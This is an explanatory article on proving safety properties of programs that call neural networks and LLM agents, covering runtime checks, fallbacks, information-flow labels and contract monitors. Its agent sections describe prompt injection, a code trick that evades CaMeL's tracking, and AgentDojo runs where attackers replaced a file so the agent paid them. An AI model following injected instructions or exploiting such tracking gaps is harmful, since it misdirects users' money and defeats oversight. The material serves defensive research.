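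The model may omit rare errors, because the algorithm as printed computes ranges only for estimates that occurred in the data. An error that the network makes 1 percent of the time in some tile has a 13 percent chance of never appearing in 200 samples.

In the second experiment, a car has to gain momentum between two hills to reach the top of one, and a network estimates its position from noisy camera images. With 100 images in each of 1,008 tiles, the paper reports a lower bound of 99.91 percent from two starting points. In both, the car starts close to the goal at or near top speed, so it needs only about three or four more steps. The paper gives no such figure for a car that starts in the valley. The main limitation it names is scalability, because finer tiles produce very large models and coarser ones give weak bounds.

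This check takes place before the system goes into use, whereas Goel and colleagues let the controller stop during a run. Their algorithm needs the expert's recorded actions from the old environment, but from the new one it needs only the situations the expert encountered, such as dashcam footage without steering data. It selects several controllers that all reproduce the recorded actions, runs one of them, and stops as soon as another would act differently. With enough data, it rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. The guarantee covers only the time before the stop, so the program still needs something safe to do afterwards, and an aircraft in flight can't pull over as a car often can.

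## What can be guaranteed without trusting the network's answers?

A program doesn't need to know its network's failure rate if it can recognise a bad answer when it gets one. The crosswind car can do this, because its contract mentions only the two readings and the network's answer, and the program has all three. Ordinary code can therefore test the guarantee on every pass:

```
change = network(reading, previous)
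if not (abs(change + 2 * reading - previous) < 1.25):
    change = previous - 2 * reading
```

After these lines, `change` satisfies the guarantee whatever the network returns. Writing the test with "not" also catches NaN, the value computers return for undefined arithmetic, because NaN is never less than any number. The code proof then applies with the call havocked, so nobody has to verify the network, and retraining it can't invalidate the proof. If the network breaks its contract on 0.1 percent of readings, the program uses the formula for those readings and the car stays on the road.

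This design needs a check that code can compute and a safe fallback. Many programs lack one or the other, including most that call large language models. For programs that do, one can still havoc the call and prove the properties that hold for every possible answer.

### Checking a proposed route

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a network proposes 17 × 23 as a factorisation of 391, the program can check it with one multiplication.

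A shortest route takes slightly more work. Suppose a network proposes the route S → B → A → G on a map with five one-way roads. Code can easily check that the roads join up and that their lengths add to 6, but the route alone doesn't show that no shorter one exists. The program therefore also asks the network for each junction's distance from S. The network returns 0 for S, 1 for B, 3 for A and 6 for G, and the program checks these numbers against every road:

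| Road | Length | Number at start plus length | Number at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| S → B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B → A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A → G | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B → G | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The last column never exceeds the one before it, so the number never rises along a road by more than that road's length. The number is 0 at S and 6 at G, so every route from S to G must be at least 6 long. The proposed route is exactly 6 long, so no route is shorter.

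Wrong numbers can't make the program accept a route that is too long. If the network returned 7 for G, the check would fail on the road from A. If it returned 5, every road would pass, but the number would not match the route's length, so the program would reject the route even though it was the shortest.

Such extra output is called a witness, and it serves the same purpose as Marabou's certificates. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) verified witness checkers for three graph problems, including shortest distances. They proved that the checkers' C code accepts exactly when the witness satisfies the stated conditions, and that these conditions imply a correct answer. They used conventional algorithms from the software library LEDA, but their proofs do not depend on how the program found the answer, so they would also apply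 to a network's answers.

Checkers also need to be proved correct. One of the three problems asks for the largest possible matching, a set of edges in which no two share an endpoint. LEDA's algorithm for it takes 15 pages to describe and implement, while the checker fits on one page. Even so, Alkassar and colleagues found that LEDA's original checker never tested whether the proposed matching used only edges of the graph.

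Language models that write formal proofs now use this design on a large scale. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), a model writes proofs, and Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step and rejects any faulty proofs. The system proved 669 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, and settled 597 of 600 conditions from program verification.

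### Why no code can check for a clear road

Suppose instead that a network receives a camera image and outputs "the road is clear". To check this answer, the program would need other code that can decide from an image whether the road is clear, but it called the network because it had no such code. A second network could check the answer, but the proof would then depend on that network.

Sometimes the image doesn't contain the answer at all. At dusk, a grey crate on grey tarmac may look exactly like an empty road. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every possible check. For this example, it involves three numbers:

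- α is the probability that the check lets the car drive on when the crate is there.
- β is the probability that it stops the car when the road is clear.
- δ measures how well the program's observations distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Formally, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has in the two situations.

The check lets the car through on a clear road with probability 1 − β. It sees only the observations, so with the crate there it still lets the car through with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Therefore

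α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the images look identical, δ is 0, and a check that misses the crate at most 1 percent of the time must also stop the car on at least 99 percent of clear roads. If δ is 0.9, it must still stop the car on at least 9 percent of them.

A check can enforce only what the program can compute from data it already has. The route planner had every road and its length, so it could compute which route was shortest on the map, but it could not have detected that a road had closed that morning.

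More data can help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because copies of the same component can share faults. Wan and colleagues point out that a system can also avoid having to distinguish the two cases. Its designers may be able to prove that the dangerous case never occurs, for example on a fenced track, or the program can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as moving forward slowly enough that hitting a crate would do no harm.

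### The fallback has to work when it takes over

In control engineering, the Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller (here, the network) with a check and a simple verified backup. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the backup only has to maintain or recover safety, so a car's backup may do nothing but brake.

Braking prevents a collision only if it starts early enough. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 65 metres away, and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. The program decides once per second, and the network always proposes keeping the same speed.

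A check that tests only whether the car will crash within the next second accepts the proposed action at 65, 45 and 25 metres. It first rejects the action at 5 metres, when braking can no longer prevent the crash. A correct check tests whether the car would have at least 40 metres left after the proposed action. It accepts the first proposal, which leaves 45 metres, and rejects the second, which would leave 25. The car then brakes and stops 5 metres before the obstacle. A check that covers only a fixed number of future steps, like Racetrack's guard, can also react too late.

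*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives a proof of this kind for a car on a straight line. An imagined opponent chooses the controller's proposal, which amounts to havoc, and the proof shows that the fallback is safe whatever the opponent chooses. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that turns a proved model into machine code that checks and corrects each action of an unverified controller. It also raises an alarm when the measured motion departs from the model, because the proof then no longer covers the real system.

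People usually write the fallback by hand, although *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) shows how a solver can compute safe actions automatically. In either case, the program must be able to discard a bad action before it has a physical effect, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes. A program can ignore a proposed acceleration, but it may be unable to reverse a payment it has already made.

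### What the check costs

A program designed this way may reject good answers. A check that rejected everything would be safe, so the safety proof doesn't show that the network is ever useful. If the fallback is another controller, a poor network makes the system slow or clumsy. If the task is factoring a very large number, there may be no practical fallback, and the program has to report that it has no answer.

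The check rejects more actions when the state is uncertain. If the sensor in the braking example can be wrong by 10 metres, a reading of 65 may mean a distance of only 55. Keeping the same speed would then leave 35 metres, so the check has to reject that action even if the true distance is 65. Here a better sensor makes the program reject fewer actions, but doesn't make it safer.

Wan and colleagues give two conditions under which one safety bound holds for every network, including one replaced during a run. The network must be able to act only through the check, and the check must be reliable for all possible actions at once. A rule that skips the check when the network reports high confidence breaks the first condition. A statistical test that evaluates one proposal at a time can break the second, because repeated attempts make a wrong approval more likely, as with the planner that proposed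 one dangerous route after another. The program can prevent this by computing the set of safe actions before it reads any proposal.

### Programs that call language models

Nobody can write a contract condition such as "the summary is accurate" or "the email asks for a refund" as a formula over a language model's output. People who verify programs that call these models therefore usually assume nothing about what the reply means. They prove properties of the surrounding program, such as which data can influence a payment or whether the program ever stops.

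These properties matter most for agents, programs that let a model choose actions such as reading a file or sending money. Each action is a call to a function known as a tool. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them.

### LLMbda: which data can influence what

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value carries labels that can mark it as untrusted, secret or both. A result inherits the labels of everything that influenced it, including the conditions that decided which branch ran. A tool that sends money can then reject any input labelled untrusted.

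Such tracking is easy to get wrong. This program, a version of a classic example, gets around the tracking in CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents:

```
tmp = true;  rich = true
if balance > threshold:  tmp = false
if tmp:                  rich = false
if rich:                 send_email(...)
```

If the secret balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false and skips the assignment to `rich`. CaMeL labels a variable only when it executes an assignment to it, so `rich` still counts as public and the email goes out. If the balance is low, the program sends no email, so whoever receives the email learns that the balance is high. LLMbda's variables can't leak a secret this way because they never change after the program creates them. The conversation with the model does change, but LLMbda stops the program if a branch that depends on a secret tries to add to a public conversation.

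The main theorem compares two runs of a program whose inputs differ only in their untrusted parts. If both runs always finish, the trusted parts of their results have the same probability distribution. If they sometimes fail to finish, the distributions can differ by at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. The same guarantees hold for the public parts of the results when the inputs differ only in their secret parts. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by the model.

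The theorem lets the model's replies follow any distribution that depends on the conversation so far, and it doesn't restrict what code a reply may contain. A separate theorem shows that the interpreter running the agents follows the language's rules, assuming each reply is an independent draw from a fixed distribution for that conversation. The programmer also has to label the data sources correctly and put checks in the sensitive tools.

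Some tasks need untrusted data to affect trusted results. For example, an agent that pays a bill has to take the amount from an untrusted file, so LLMbda has an instruction, `endorse`, that relabels a value as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data this way can't leak secrets, but once the data is endorsed, the theorem no longer limits how it affects trusted results.

They tested the LLMbda agent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Using GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75 percent of the tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL completed 67 percent with its security policies off and 37.5 percent with them on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. In two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never include. The remaining 423 runs are therefore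 a harder test, and they include both successful attacks.

In both runs, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent endorsed the contents and paid the attacker. The program allowed this flow of information, so neither run contradicts the theorems. Removing `endorse` makes the attack fail, but it also makes some legitimate tasks fail. For the two models tested with and without `endorse`, removing it reduced the share of completed tasks from 75 to 62.5 percent and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent.

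### λ_A: types and termination

In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) describes an agent as a composition of functions and gives each function a type. A model call has the type "text to text". The main theorem is that a program whose types fit together either produces a value of the expected type or stops with a defined error when the program's own test rejects an output. Liu also proves that a loop with a limit of n steps ends after at most n repetitions. Liu checked the core theory in Rocq.

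The proofs assume that the model always gives the same reply to the same input and that every model and tool call returns, although real services time out. The printed argument for the loop also assumes that each repetition starts at most one more. The typing rules don't enforce this, so a function that calls itself twice also has a valid type, and with a limit of 20 it could repeat more than a million times.

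A third theorem bounds an agent's cost by n times the price of its most expensive call. But a typical repetition makes two calls, one to the model and one to a tool, so the bound should be twice as high. Liu's tests use the doubled number of calls, and no agent exceeded it.

Liu also built a tool that looks for errors in agents' configuration files. It reported that 786 of 835 files from GitHub were incomplete, but many of these agents define the missing parts in Python code. In a sample of 50 reported errors, only 27 were genuine. When the tool also read the Python code, it still reported all 27 genuine errors, with only one false alarm.

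A loop can end on time without completing its task. Under the formal rules, a loop that reaches its limit returns its current input, which has the right type but may be unrelated to the question.

### ContrAgent: contracts on sequences of actions

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, also use contracts with an assumption and a guarantee, but enforce them while the agent runs. Their system, ContrAgent, applies each contract to the agent's sequence of tool calls. In one example, the agent must get approval before issuing a refund, and no refund may exceed $42.

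ContrAgent translates each contract into a finite automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. The refund automaton starts in the state "not yet approved" and moves to "approved" after an approval. A refund request before approval, or one for more than $42 after approval, moves it to a third state, "violated". If an approved agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs and sends the model the rule the call would have broken.

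Xiao and colleagues sketch a proof about guarantees that a run can break only at a definite moment, such as "no refund before approval". For such guarantees, a finished run is in violation exactly when some earlier point in the run had already made the violation permanent. Checking a run live and reviewing its recording later therefore give the same result in principle. ContrAgent uses a faster method that never raises a false alarm but may detect a violation late. It also can't force an action to happen. If the contract requires a confirmation after every refund, ContrAgent can only remind the agent and record a failure at the end.

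None of this depends on the model, but the software around the agent must report every call correctly, and the contracts must express the real policy. Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a written policy permits some requests and forbids others. A language model helped write the contracts for these experiments, and people reviewed them.

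| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Policy included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent of the forbidden tasks, while putting the policy in the prompt blocked 45 percent. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68 percent.

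On recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have reduced their success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Most of the attacks the contracts missed involved no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted a misleading reply. The others used tool calls whose inputs were all legitimate values.

### Wrong answers that satisfy every guarantee

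A program can satisfy all of these guarantees and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a vase arrived broken and asks for $40 back, and the agent approves the request and issues the refund. The refund is a mistake, even though every value has the right type, the agent stops within its limit, no untrusted text reaches a tool that forbids it, and the approval comes before the payment.

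A contract could have prevented this only if ordinary code could check the relevant fact. For example, if the refund depended on whether the parcel had arrived, and the shop's database held a delivery record, the code could look it up before allowing the refund. If the only evidence is a photograph of the vase, the program has to use a model to interpret it.

Even when a machine checks the proof, people still have to choose the right property to prove. In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), an AI coding agent wrote some of the proofs and Lean checked them all, but people had to confirm that the theorems expressed what they wanted. Similarly, if someone mistypes a $42 limit as $420, ContrAgent will enforce the wrong limit just as reliably.
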